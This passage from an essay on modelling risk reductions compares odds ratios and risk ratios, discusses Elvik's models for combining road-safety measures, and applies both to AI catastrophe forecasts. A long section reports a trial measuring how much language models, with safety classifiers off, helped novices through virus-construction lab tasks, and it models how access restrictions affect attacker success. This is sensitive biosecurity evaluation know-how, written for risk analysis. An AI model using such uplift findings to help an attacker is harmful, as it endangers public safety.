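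Doi and colleagues replied that the pattern came from the way trials get into meta-analyses. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, rejected this and called the original argument circular because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that the odds ratio is constant under that model. They compared the odds ratio and the risk ratio with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and found that which measure was steadier depended on the setting. In some meta-analyses, only the risk ratio carried over. They concluded that neither measure is universally portable and that researchers should report how an effect changes with baseline risk.

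Doi and colleagues had also found that meta-analyses based on risk ratios varied less than those based on odds ratios, which was awkward for their case. They discounted this finding, arguing that risk ratios are squeezed towards 1 when an outcome is common and so look alike whatever the treatment does. That is reasonable, but it means that low variation alone can't identify the right measure.

The choice has practical consequences for patients. In a meta-analysis of hormone therapy for prostate cancer, where the death rate ranged from 2% to 59% across studies, the combined odds ratio was 0.64 and the combined risk ratio 0.75. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, the first predicts a cut of 3.4 percentage points and the second 2.5. (Doi and colleagues give 58 and 80 as the numbers of such patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death, but those figures belong to a 5% risk. At 10% they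 are about 30 and 40.)

Statisticians still disagree about whether to assume a constant risk ratio or a constant odds ratio across baseline risks. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) quotes one recommendation to assume a constant risk ratio unless there is evidence against it, and another view that a constant odds ratio is more plausible when outcomes are common. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the argument from Doi and colleagues that a single risk ratio can't hold across widely varying baselines, because no risk can exceed 100%. This argument is strong for things that raise a risk, since nothing can double a risk of 60%, but weaker for a policy that lowers one, because a 30% cut is possible from any baseline.

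*Hidden in Plain Sight* is mainly about a different property of the odds ratio, which is that the ratio for an average risk can differ from the ratio in every case being averaged. This matters to anyone whose baseline is an average over several possibilities. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and a policy halves the odds in both cases. The risks fall to 5.3% and 81.8%, so the average falls from 50% to 43.5%. The odds ratio for the average risk is 0.77, although it is 0.5 in each case. An analyst who applied 0.5 to the 50% average would get 33%. By contrast, a policy that reduces the risk by the same percentage in both cases also reduces the average by that percentage. The problem nearly disappears at low risks: if the two cases are 2% and 18%, the odds ratio for the average is 0.52.

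### Several measures on one road

Medical trials mostly test one treatment at a time, whereas governments usually adopt road safety measures in groups. Road engineers commonly estimate the joint effect by multiplying the share of accidents that each measure leaves. If street lighting removes 30% of accidents and speed cameras remove 20%, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the accidents remain, a 44% cut. AI risk models combine relative reductions in the same way.

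Elvik (2009), in *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects*, calls this the common residuals model and compares it with the *dominant* common residuals model, in which the most effective measure weakens the effects of the others. The usual formula for the second model multiplies the shares of accidents that remain after each measure, then raises the product to the power of the smallest share. For lighting and cameras that is 0.56 to the power of 0.7, or 0.67, so the estimated reduction in accidents is 33% instead of 44%.

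Applied to a 10% risk and a series of AI policies that would each remove 30% of it alone, the two models give these results:

| Policies in place | Effects multiply | Strongest policy dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 3.7% |

The second formula is only a rule of thumb. If one measure removes 30% of accidents and another removes less than about 14%, the formula predicts that the two together will remove fewer accidents than the first alone, which makes no sense when the measures don't interfere with each other.

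Elvik found only a few studies of places that had introduced several measures together, and their results were consistent with both models. The models are hard to tell apart when accident counts are small. If a road would have had 100 accidents without lighting and cameras, one model predicts 56 and the other 67, while the count typically varies by 7 or 8 through chance. With 1,000 accidents, the predictions are 560 and 666 and the chance variation is about 25. An analyst could then tell the models apart, but only by also knowing the baseline and the separate effects accurately.

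The best evidence against simple multiplication came from a safety programme in Victoria, Australia, between 1990 and 1996. A study of the programme indicated that measures had weaker effects when combined. The study covered only one programme, and Elvik describes his paper as exploratory. He later wrote that the interactions between measures were still poorly understood and that an analysis could give only a range of likely outcomes.

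The Victorian result is a reason to treat the multiplied total for a package of AI policies as optimistic when the policies act on the same failures. Two measures against speeding, for example, will mostly affect the same drivers. The result provides little evidence about policies that depend on each other to work.

### A trial of one step

Road and hospital records concern other dangers, but one randomised trial has tested a step that appears in AI risk models. Models of AI-assisted bioterrorism usually include the chance that someone without training could do the laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language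 models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Without being taught the techniques, participants worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

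People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

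The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold increase from a base rate of 6.6%.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would finish without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, compared with the four who did. The forecasts were clearly too high, but their ratio, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't refute it.

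Even within this one trial, a modeller's conclusion depends on whether the effect is encoded as a risk ratio or an odds ratio. In the core sequence, 6.6% succeed without AI. Applying the gain from growing cells to that baseline predicts 8.2% success with AI if the modeller uses the risk ratio (about 1.25), and 11.2% if they use the odds ratio (about 1.8).

Multiplying the gains on separate tasks would be a worse mistake. The same statistical model put the gain on the three core tasks together at 1.32, whereas multiplying a gain of 1.42 for each task would give 1.42³, or about 2.9. One likely reason for the gap is that the few people who can finish the hardest task tend to finish the others, so help with the easier tasks adds little to the number who complete all three.

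### What the trial implies for restricting access

A safeguard that denied language models to attackers would at best lower their chance of success to that of the internet-only group. If AI multiplies the chance of success by u, denying it to all attackers cuts this step's probability by a fraction 1 − 1/u. The cut shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers who find another model. The table assumes that the number of attackers doesn't change.

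| AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by | Cut if nobody finds another model | Cut if 40% of attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the interval) | −35% | −21% |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 30% | 18% |
| 2.62 (high end) | 62% | 37% |

A negative cut means that AI hindered the attacker, so removing it helps them. The trial can't rule this out, although the participants' progress through the steps makes it less likely.

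These figures leave out several ways AI could matter. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and its materials, so the trial did not measure how much AI helps someone obtain them. Participants with AI were more likely to start each task, and if the same holds for attackers, AI may increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. The participants were mostly undergraduates who worked alone and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined group would have more time and could share the work.

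The trial also used older models. At its start, participants had systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and assembling DNA was one of the two tasks where far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific models make fewer such errors, and that novices will probably get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

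Some evidence suggests that better models might not change the result much. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because hands-on techniques are easier to learn by watching, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The researchers also used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so members of the public may have had less help from the same systems.

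Nobody knows how u will change, so a modeller should enter u itself and calculate the benefit of a restriction from it. Suppose a later model multiplied a novice's chances by 5. This step would be about 3.5 times as likely as with the mid-2025 models, and denying access completely would remove 80% of that probability. A modeller who had recorded "restricting access cuts the risk by 30%" would apply the 30% to the higher baseline and conclude that most of the danger remained, although the restriction would return attackers to their chances without AI.

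### No events to count

Medical researchers could compare measures of effect because they had tens of thousands of meta-analyses, and Elvik could at least compare roads before and after a programme. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and one that ended humanity could happen only once. If a policy cut the risk from 1% a year to 0.7%, researchers would need about 15,000 years of records with the policy and another 15,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same formula that gives 1,500 novices per group.

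Baseline risks in drug trials also differ in kind from those in AI forecasts. A trial may include some patients with a 5% risk of death and others with a 20% risk, and researchers can see what the drug does in each group. If it cuts deaths by 30% in both, that is evidence about how bodies respond to the drug. Two analysts who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 60% hold different beliefs about the same world. Whether a safety programme would remove the same share of the risk under both analysts' assumptions depends on why they disagree, and no collection of trials provides evidence about that.
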